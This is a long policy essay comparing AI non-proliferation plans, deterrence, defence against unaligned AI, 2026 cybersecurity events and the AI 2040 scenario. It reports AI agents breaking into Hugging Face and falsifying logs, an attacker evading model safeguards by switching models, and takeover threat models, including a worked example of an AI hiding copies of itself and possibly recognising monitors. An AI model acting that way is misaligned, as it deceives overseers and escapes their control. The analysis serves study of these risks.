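Deterrence needs a limit that both sides recognise, such as "no training above 10^24 operations", even if that limit is too high or too low. The two sides could disagree about what breaks a rule such as "no destabilising bid for dominance", because a company's next model may look like an ordinary product to its own government and a path to superintelligence to a rival's. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining the thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked" problems that have no purely technical solution.

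A state also has to see a rival's progress in time to respond. Satellites can show a new data centre but not a better algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it possible that AIs could take over AI research and make it ten times as fast. A project would then make more than a year's progress, at the old rate, in six weeks, and an intelligence report that arrived six weeks late would miss all of it.

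States with poor information are also likely to attack the wrong projects. Suppose that one in twenty large foreign projects is a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag 90% of those but also 10% of the others. About two-thirds of the flagged projects would then be harmless. A government whose harmless project was destroyed might well retaliate, and the misunderstanding could lead to war between two nuclear powers.

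Secret sabotage lowers this risk but also weakens the deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives saboteurs cover. But if a government blames a bug for its failed training run, it does not learn that its rival will stop the next one.

The strategy also conflicts with other security advice. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect models against well-funded terrorists but not against the most capable states, partly because an impenetrable project would alarm its rivals. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect against theft even by a team backed by a leading state. Developers can't fully satisfy both, and a project that a foreign government can sabotage is probably open to theft as well.

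### How the two plans differ

| | MIRI draft | Superintelligence Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Who may build more capable AI | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions | States whose projects their rivals will tolerate |
| For how long | As long as necessary, possibly decades | An unspecified period, but not decades |
| What ends the restriction | A proven alignment method and controls on misuse | Enough transparency for rivals to stop feeling threatened |
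| What a violator faces | Sanctions first, force as a last resort | Sabotage by any rival that feels threatened |

The MIRI draft would end the restriction in a way that is better for alignment than a standoff between rivals would. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and broadly agree on which methods work, and until the world has a cautious, jointly monitored project. Rivals in a standoff may relax their restrictions for reasons unrelated to alignment. For example, two governments that could see into each other's laboratories might feel secure even though both were wrong about whether their AIs were aligned.

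Deterrence can begin without a treaty and could delay the most reckless projects while governments negotiate one. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the fear of sabotage to encourage verification. The two plans are therefore less opposed than they look. The MIRI draft ultimately relies on the same threat, but it specifies in advance what would justify carrying it out.

### Cheaper training

Both plans get weaker as training needs less computing. Scher and colleagues use a low estimate, in which the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in a little over four. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, it would take 1,000 chips in one year and 100 in two. Searchers who can reliably find only the largest sites would then have very little time before dangerous projects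 became too small for them to find.

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. By one estimate, a single idea, the transformer, reduced it about sevenfold. If the research ban slowed progress to 20% a year, the number of chips needed would take more than twelve years to fall from 10,000 to 1,000. But monitoring declared chips cannot rule out a secret data centre where somebody is finding and using better algorithms. The ban also depends on people revealing secret research, and a project in which AI agents do most of the research needs fewer people who might reveal it.

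Deterrence has no comparable way to slow algorithmic progress. It works best against a few huge, visible data centres. If a hundred groups could each train a dangerous model in a warehouse, no state could find and sabotage them all, and many of the groups would have no government behind them that a rival could threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that tracking chips will keep such groups from getting enough to train one, but that works only while dangerous training needs a lot of chips.

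### The arms-control record

States have accepted painful limits on their weapons before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, each agreed to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. These inspections show that rivals can agree to let each other's officials into sensitive places when both benefit.

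Governments have been more reluctant to ban what they can't check. The test-ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. For the same reason, governments may agree to limit large data centres but leave out small ones. That would be a useful start, but it would stop working as training got cheaper.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear states well below what it would otherwise have been. Still, India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and then tested a weapon in 2006. The world has survived these failures, but if one unaligned superintelligence is enough for a catastrophe, an AI agreement with the same record would fail. Treaties can also end early. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely,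 but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

The record of sabotage is no better. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but both countries still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Such attacks can gain time. But these were attacks by strong states on a weaker one, so we can infer little from them about how China would respond to an attack on its data centres, or the United States to an attack on its own. The American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

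### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up what the White House calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which they also promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

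InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. One likely reason for a notification is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it.

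The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

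In the same month, the United States tightened its chip controls. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which let them train on hardware they could not import. Since 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced chips have required a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to chips abroad.

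That would be a considerable delay, and it suggests that controlling chips gives the United States real power over the pace of Chinese AI. But the rule limits only one side, and it doesn't assure either government about what the other is doing. It also gives China more reason to make its own chips, which would be harder for outsiders to track. The United States could instead offer access to chips in return for inspections, much as the MIRI draft reserves chips for states that accept monitoring.

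Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence in September. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and reviews in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

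The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This is a much lower standard than the usual one, and some current models may already meet it. A second definition, AI able to disempower humanity, is close to takeover-capable AI. Since nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will meet either definition, the new agency would need a measurable substitute, such as a limit on computing power.

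These steps complete parts of the first two stages of MIRI's path. The leaders have acknowledged a shared danger, their governments have agreed to talk, and the incident channel could become one of the secure connections a treaty needs. The bill, if passed, would give one country legal authority to enforce a limit at home. The two governments still have no agreed limit on training, no shared list of chips, no inspectors in each other's data centres and no procedure for deciding whether someone has cheated. *AI 2040* assumes they can settle all of this in time.

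As a modest next step, each government could give the other a list of its data centres above 10 megawatts. Each could check much of the other's list by satellite, without new technology or foreign inspectors, and use the new channel to ask about any large site missing from it.

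## Defending against unaligned AI that gets built

Such lists would leave out any hidden site. If one hidden project is enough to cause a catastrophe, prevention has to work every time. But aligned AIs may be able to contain an unaligned one after it is built, because they will be more numerous and have more resources. If so, the world would not need strict non-proliferation, which means keeping the ability to build takeover-capable AI from everyone who would build it without adequate safety. Barten hoped for such containment in 2023 but guessed that attackers would win.

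Whether defenders can protect against unaligned AI depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given level of AI capability and resources. Running more AI than the attacker doesn't guarantee a successful defence. Suppose defenders run a hundred times as much AI as an attacker but have a thousand equally important systems to protect. If they divide their AI evenly, each system gets a tenth of what the attacker can direct at any one of them. But if all thousand systems run the same software, the defenders can search for its flaws together, and one repair protects every system whose owner installs it.

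### A slow takeover and a sudden attack

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) consider two ways an unaligned AI might try to take control. One is a slow takeover, in which companies and perhaps armed forces come to depend on an AI that hides its aims. The AI uses its position to gain control of money, factories and robots. Once it is strong enough, it strikes everywhere at once, for example with engineered diseases or autonomous weapons.

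A sudden attack could come from a less capable AI, perhaps one that is superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. It might escape from its laboratory and immediately attack power grids and banks, try to get a known pathogen made, or blackmail people into working for it. Such an attack would be unlikely to succeed, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may prefer a small chance of success now to waiting and having none. It might also attack because it overestimates its chances or wants something less than control of the world.

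Barten and Martin propose several imperfect layers of defence. Specialised protection would make computer networks, power stations and the supply of dangerous biological materials harder to exploit. Safety research and monitoring would detect misaligned AIs before or after release. AI advisers would help officials understand a crisis and respond in time.

In their worked example, a logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its alignment tests even though it is trying to secure its own control of the network. After release, it hides copies of itself in other systems and breaks into warehouse controls, presenting all this as a way to improve reliability. Security software detects unusual encrypted traffic, and an independent monitor flags the amount of computing power the AI uses to copy itself. Decision-support tools connect the two warnings, and people isolate the AI's servers before it can do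 more. The example illustrates how later layers of defence can make up for a failed test, but it favours the defenders because LogiCore-7 leaves traces and needs time. An AI that recognised the monitors, as recent models recognise tests, might leave fewer traces.

Layered defences help because an attack has to get through every layer. But an attacker can choose which field to attack in. Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem", which is closer to a definition than a theorem, holds that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in any one field that is sufficient for a takeover. Suppose there are four such fields, and the defence has a 99% chance of holding in each of three and a 60% chance in the fourth. The chance that it holds in all four is 58%. Perfecting the three strong defences would raise this only to 60%, but improving the weak one to 80% would raise it to 78%.

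| Field | Balance today, as Barten and Martin judge it | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attackers | Whether detection and vaccines can keep up with new pathogens |
| Computer security | Moderately favours attackers | How fast defenders find flaws and adopt better protection |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours attackers | Whether AI helps people check claims more than it helps spread false ones |
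| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Whether AI advisers can protect people from manipulation |
| Physical defence | Depends on the situation | New weapons, and how fast defenders can respond |
| Economic resources | Uncertain | How much an attacker can get illegally |

Barten and Martin call these judgements speculative, but it is worrying that none of the fields clearly favours defenders. The last row matters for Christiano's hope that aligned AIs will use up the opportunities an unaligned one needs to grow, because law-abiding AIs can't use up the opportunities for theft. Barten and Martin conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, so a world with many AIs could still face an existential threat after developers had solved alignment.

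### What holds the defenders back

An aligned AI answers to owners who have to obey the law. An AI working for a private security company could protect its clients' computers but would have few legal ways to do more. A police AI could act only within its own country and only after somebody had broken a law, so it could not stop an AI that gained power entirely by legal persuasion. A military AI could act abroad, but its target's government might treat that as an act of war. The unaligned AI could break into any server it liked and hire people with stolen money. Defenders would also have some advantages, including lawful access to money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities.

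The owner of a dangerous AI may also refuse to let anyone stop it. Some owners won't believe their AI is a threat, and others may want it to take over because they think it would run the world better. Governments could give defensive AIs wider legal powers, but those powers would be dangerous if misused.

The AI researcher Steve Byrnes is more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He argues that powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones because of imbalances between offence and defence, limited resources and people's lack of trust in the good AGIs. He thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction, or building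 an enormous defence system after an AGI has caused a catastrophe. Byrnes considers all three unlikely to happen.

The lack of trust may be the hardest of these problems to solve, because it is reasonable. Suppose an aligned AI detects an attack and asks to shut down a country's electricity grid within the hour. Its owners can't tell whether the warning is correct, and an unaligned AI that wanted the grid shut down would make the same request. If they take a day to check, a real attack may have succeeded by then. The delay is worse if the damage is permanent, as it would be if the attacker started a nuclear war. But if the AI acts without permission, its owners no longer control it. More testing beforehand would help, but only as far as the tests were convincing.

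Herd worries that many aligned AIs with different owners could still destroy each other. Herd thinks this kind of defence could work against early AGI, but not against a superintelligence that invents entirely new strategies. In a comment on Barten and Martin's post, Herd calls it a stopgap that might provide months to years of extra safety. That could be very valuable if people used the time to negotiate an agreement or improve alignment methods.

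### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more hopeful about defence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend that governments reject non-proliferation and invest in resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and people to remain in control. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning nobody knows whether the risk is above zero, but they think defences against human attackers would also help against an unaligned AI.

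They argue that an AI writing a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. To prevent every harmful email, a developer would have to block many harmless ones. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the theft no matter which AI or person wrote the message. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers exploit them.

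Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can't enforce non-proliferation for long, because knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that trying to enforce it does harm. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many products will depend on the same model, and a flaw in that model will make them all vulnerable. Fewer outside researchers will be able to study the models closely. And if a government has relied on keeping AI scarce, a single theft of a model's weights could leave it unprotected.

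Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), gives a historical example of restriction going wrong. The American government once tried to limit encryption software because criminals could use it. It restricted exports, proposed a back door for the authorities and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of secure banking and shopping online. Had the restrictions lasted, almost everything people now do on the internet would be less well defended.

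According to the essay, governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. So although resilience is less intrusive than non-proliferation, it is not necessarily easier to achieve.

These arguments are good when applied to human misuse of AI only moderately more capable than today's, but weaker when applied to AI capable of takeover, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede. Some of the measures they favour, such as encouraging open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open model after release. Scher and colleagues object that at least one new technology will almost certainly be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually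 wins, attackers may be able to strike before defenders finish protecting everything.

Resilience can also make drastic responses tolerable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes between keeping a rogue AI containable and being able to survive the containment measures, which may include shutting down critical infrastructure. If hospitals and food suppliers could work for a week without the internet, a false alarm would do less damage, so officials could disconnect a network on weaker evidence. Owners could also act on an AI's warning before they were sure of it, which would ease the problem of trust.

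### Cybersecurity in 2026

Computer security is the best test of these arguments so far, because both attackers and defenders already use capable AI. In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, an open-source program that directs teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in a network. It was meant for security staff testing their own systems, but criminals were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that copies remain available.

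The security firm Check Point could study these attacks closely because ten users of ARTEX had left their databases exposed. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), the agents in one campaign pursued 292 objectives and produced 400,791 messages without further instructions from their operators. The agents found serious weaknesses, but the campaign, which aimed to steal cryptocurrency, earned nothing. Agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft. One operator ran into the safeguards on an Anthropic model and switched to more permissive Chinese models, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about relying on restrictions in the model.

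In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had breached systems or taken services offline. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses but could now work faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that they mostly exploited basic mistakes such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems. The NCSC expects AI to become the best defence in time, but wants organisations to correct these mistakes first.

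AI has also made it much easier to find flaws in software. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, although Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that some of it comes from organisations adding old flaws to their records.

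The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, but the total has grown, so that share amounts to about 1,400 flaws for 2026, compared with about 670 for 2025. VulnCheck found that in the first half of 2026 the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200, but the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity still thought AI was more likely to help defenders for now, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

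Defenders have more trouble fixing flaws than finding them. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to its Mythos model so they can secure critical software before attackers have similar tools. By 2 November, the project had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic's public list marked 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September. At that rate, fixing the 4,866 reported flaws would take more than fifty years.

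The real situation is better than that. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the list covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Mozilla, which has its own engineers, fixed 271 flaws for a single version of its Firefox browser. Many reports are also wrong. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, checked 34 of them and found that 19 were not security flaws. But somebody still has to check each report, and Help Net Security (2026), in *Anthropic*, quotes that company as calling the difficulty of fixing flaws a major challenge.

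### What stronger attackers could do

Attackers much stronger than the users of ARTEX are already possible. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The model devised new techniques and built its own tools, rather than just exploiting basic mistakes quickly.

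The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards and some of the network's Windows protections, and a misconfigured router gave the model a better starting position than intended. Above all, no person or AI was there to respond to an intrusion. An intruder with a 20% risk of detection at each of ten steps has only an 11% chance of finishing unseen. The NCSC says the test does not prove a model could evade a capable security team. But it warns, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

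We can therefore infer little about an unaligned AI from the steady share of flaws that attackers exploit. That share reflects the abilities and aims of today's attackers, and it includes only exploitation that somebody noticed. An AI preparing a slow takeover would try to avoid notice. It would also need only some of the world's computers, so it could choose the worst defended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that many organisations struggle with even basic security. In The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, predicted that AI would eventually make the country far more secure, but only after a painful period for those unable to use it for defence. That period might be long enough for an unaligned AI to take over.

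### The head start defenders need

To get through such a period safely, defenders need to have the new capability before attackers do, for at least

time to find flaws + time to repair them + time to install the repairs

Suppose finding the important flaws takes one month, repairing them takes three, and getting hospitals, schools and small companies to install the repairs takes six. Defenders then need a ten-month head start. Open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by six or seven months, so many systems would be exposed for three or four months. If AI halved the time for finding and repairing flaws, defenders would still need eight months, because installation takes most of the time.

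Developers can give defenders some of this time through early access, as Anthropic did. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that modest restrictions can help for a few months, provided that defenders use that time. Longer programmes may come too late. For example, the UK is building Cyber Shield, which is a five-year programme according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Some of its AI agents will probe critical systems for weaknesses and others will defend them, under the control of the organisations that own the systems (The Record).

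Biological attacks may be much harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A software fix can reach millions of computers in a day, and a company can restore damaged files from backups. A vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and distributed, and the deaths that occur in the meantime can't be reversed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that research meant for defence can help attackers.

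Suppose an engineered disease starts with 100 cases and doubles every week. If a vaccine stopped it after ten weeks, about 100,000 people would have caught it. If stopping it took twenty weeks, about 105 million people would have caught it. An attacker could also release several diseases at once, so even a fast vaccine programme might not be enough.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that information alone does not make a biological weapon. An attacker also needs materials, special equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to get. This is a strong argument that chatbots won't enable every terrorist to cause a pandemic. It is weaker against an AI capable of takeover, which could pay skilled people to do the laboratory work or deceive them into doing it. But that AI would still need somebody to supply the DNA, so governments could now require suppliers to screen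 every order, even before anyone knows which AI might be behind one.

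## AI 2040: a complete plan examined step by step

Screening DNA orders is worth doing under almost any plan, but such measures still have to fit into a sequence of events that ends safely. The most detailed attempt so far to describe one is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It covers the years from 2027 to 2040, with details in more than a dozen supplements. One supplement, Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, is for a company with a short lead, while the main plan tries to give the whole world about ten years to prepare. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan's authors don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but believe they can slow it down until the world is ready.

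### What the plan assumes about America and China

Only the main policies in *AI 2040* are recommendations. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors and the head of the AI Futures Project, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that readers should take almost everything else as a prediction of what would follow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the text, explains that the American government makes only good choices, by the writers' choice, while other countries behave as they normally would and try to thwart America when that benefits them. Readers can therefore fairly object if China acts against its own interests, but not on the grounds that a real president might be less wise.

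In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 election, and the next president has five plans to choose from. Under Plan D, for "default", companies race to superintelligence. Under Plan C, America uses its lead to work on safety, which allows a delay of a few months. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to make the lead last longer. Plan S, for "shut it all down", stops the development of new models. Plan A is a verified deal with China to slow down. AI 2040 also includes short versions of Plans B, C and D, in which talks with China fail because America won't let China verify American compliance.

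Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders would probably refuse Plan A today. They don't seem to take loss of control very seriously, and they believe time is on their side. More incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face might change their minds. They might also change their minds if they realised that America's larger supply of chips will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives, since a deal would then be better for China than losing. Under the plan, America would keep its advantage in chips but give up its advantage in algorithms, because everyone would see how its companies train their models. Kokotajlo thinks this is a smaller concession than it sounds, since Chinese spies are probably getting the algorithms anyway.

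A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan distinguishes between the interests of the American president, Congress and the AI companies, but treats China as a single actor. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich could still weaken Xi Jinping and the people around him. The reply was that losing the race would put those leaders' power, and even their lives, in much greater danger. That reply is convincing only if the leaders believe they are losing, and at present they probably don't.

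### From the deal to superintelligence

| When | What happens | Link it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | America and China declare their chips and stop new training for about six months | Prevention |
| 2029 to 2030 | They take joint control of new chips and move existing ones into monitored data centres | Prevention |
| From 2030 | Developers publish their research | Adoption, and part of the solution |
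| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability in step | Prevention |
| Mid-2030s | They pause at about the level of the best human experts | Time to find a solution |
| Until about 2040 | AIs work on alignment | Solution |
| About 2040 | People hand some powers to aligned AIs, and superintelligence follows | Lasting prevention |

*Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the plan, describes the opening steps. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and nobody starts a new training run while the two governments negotiate the lasting rules. Existing models can stay in service if inspectors fit the data centres with devices that prevent large training runs. Kokotajlo says the governments could start even without such devices, by sending people to check by touch that the chips are cold. But the chips would bring in no revenue during the 6 to 18 months it would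 take to build monitored data centres.

The two governments control chips jointly, much as in the MIRI draft. They license buyers, trace existing chips and audit each other's data centres.

Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A lets the world's computing power keep growing. This would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because with the chips of 2033 rivals might need only a month for work that would have taken a year in 2029. Plan A therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres. New chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Alternatively, America could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without firing missiles at cities. If the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before it.

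AI 2040 proposes "total research transparency", a rule that data centres training AI would publish logs of their activity in real time, including the design of each model and the methods used to train and align it. Customers' conversations and the models' weights would stay private. Publishing the logs would make adoption much easier, because every developer would get a new alignment method at once, with full records of how it was used, and outsiders could see who had applied it.

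Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, supports the proposal in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Cotra describes transparency as the main way the countries would decide what to regulate, and considers Plan A the most comprehensive vision of how things could go well if alignment is very difficult. Publication exposes cheating and also lets governments, scientists and rival companies argue from the same evidence. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. Kokotajlo replies that a company audited monthly has a month to misbehave between visits, and that a few officials might not recognise dangerous work presented as harmless alignment research.

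In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba train more capable models under the shared limit, and people everywhere can use them. Each government still regulates its own companies. Over a year or two, other countries that have large AI programmes or help make chips join what AI 2040 calls the Consortium.

The pause in the mid-2030s comes when AI matches the best human experts in essentially every profession. Without the deal, developers would have reached this level in 2030. According to AI 2040, such AIs would be able to do most of the alignment research but still be weak enough for people to control. Until the AIs can be trusted, people keep them in closely guarded data centres and monitor everything they do.

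The economic changes would be enormous even during the pause. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The government pays every citizen a dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for falling prices. Governments limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots, partly because unequal growth could start another arms race. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of America growing by 150% a year and China by 100%, which would make America nine times larger after ten years. The arithmetic is right if they start at the same size:

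(2.5 ÷ 2)^10 = 1.25^10 ≈ 9.3

Both rates are extraordinary, though. Ten years at 100% would multiply an economy by 1,024.

The alignment work has two stages. In the first, researchers would spend a few years improving the training data, redesigning models to make their reasoning easier to read, and retraining them as often as necessary. Kokotajlo hopes this would produce AIs that are honest in every situation people can test, although nobody could prove that they would stay honest in a new one. In the second stage, a vast number of these AIs would look for a stronger solution, such as a new kind of AI whose properties people can prove mathematically. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to find one, but a billion honest AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people might need only a few years.

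The number of AIs may matter less than this suggests, because the need for human judgement limits how much they can speed up research. If the limit were a fourfold speedup, five years would produce at most twenty years' worth of research. The plan allows for this, since the pause can continue until alignment is solved.

Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons. Human governments keep control of ordinary policy. This protects the world against people who might break the deal, so the AIs no longer have to hurry. In the scenario, the AIs build superintelligence soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten says this is only for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long.

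### What the estimates rest on

AI 2040 estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. To test the plan, the paper imagines that the Chinese Communist Party runs a covert AI project beneath a hydroelectric power station, breaking the agreed limit. The project has smuggled chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. The 98.5% and 500,000 figures are consistent if China has about a sixth of the world's computing power, because 1.5% of that sixth is about 500,000 H100s.

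AI 2040 calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One reader found this baffling, since the leading companies were only about a year from superintelligence when the pause began. The AI Futures Project replied that those companies would have had about half the world's chips working on AI research, about 200 times as many as the covert project has.

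The estimate also depends on slow progress in algorithms. The covert project could work as fast as those companies would have once the computing needed for a given result had fallen 200-fold. If it falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, this would take a little over two years. At threefold a year, it would take just under five, and it would take more than ten only if the rate were below 1.7-fold a year. This crude check suggests that finding 98.5% of the chips won't be enough if research continues at anything like its present speed.

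Verification looks cheap by comparison. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. The technology would take one or two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Plan A's authors see a 5% to 20% chance that it or something like it happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%, and compares the plan to Russian roulette with everyone. Kokotajlo thinks that under present conditions AIs would probably turn on people. If the risk without the plan is 50%, making the plan ten percentage points more likely would reduce the total risk by 0.1 × (50 − 15) = 3.5 percentage points, which would justify a lot of effort.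 But these probabilities are personal judgements, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already changed the estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

The group has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten of them started with America and China informally agreeing to something like Plan A, and these ended much better on average. Some still ended badly. In one, the AIs were aligned, but the American president used them to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi. Nobody can estimate the odds of success from ten games, but the games can reveal ways to fail that the designers had missed.

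### Why the authors don't want to go more slowly

Going too fast risks misaligned AI and social upheaval, but AI 2040 argues that delay is also dangerous, mainly because the deal could collapse. Russia suspended the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was fully in force for barely two years. If the deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years and a 92% chance within fifty.

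A longer pause also gives a covert project more time, and dangerous projects become harder to find as training gets cheaper. Even if the deal holds, delay leaves the world exposed for longer to other disasters that AI could help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

Kokotajlo says the group's modelling suggested that the optimum was close to ten years. The group would go more slowly if alignment proved difficult or society struggled to adapt, and faster if the AIs looked well aligned and the next American government was about to abandon the deal.

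### Cheap algorithms and public research

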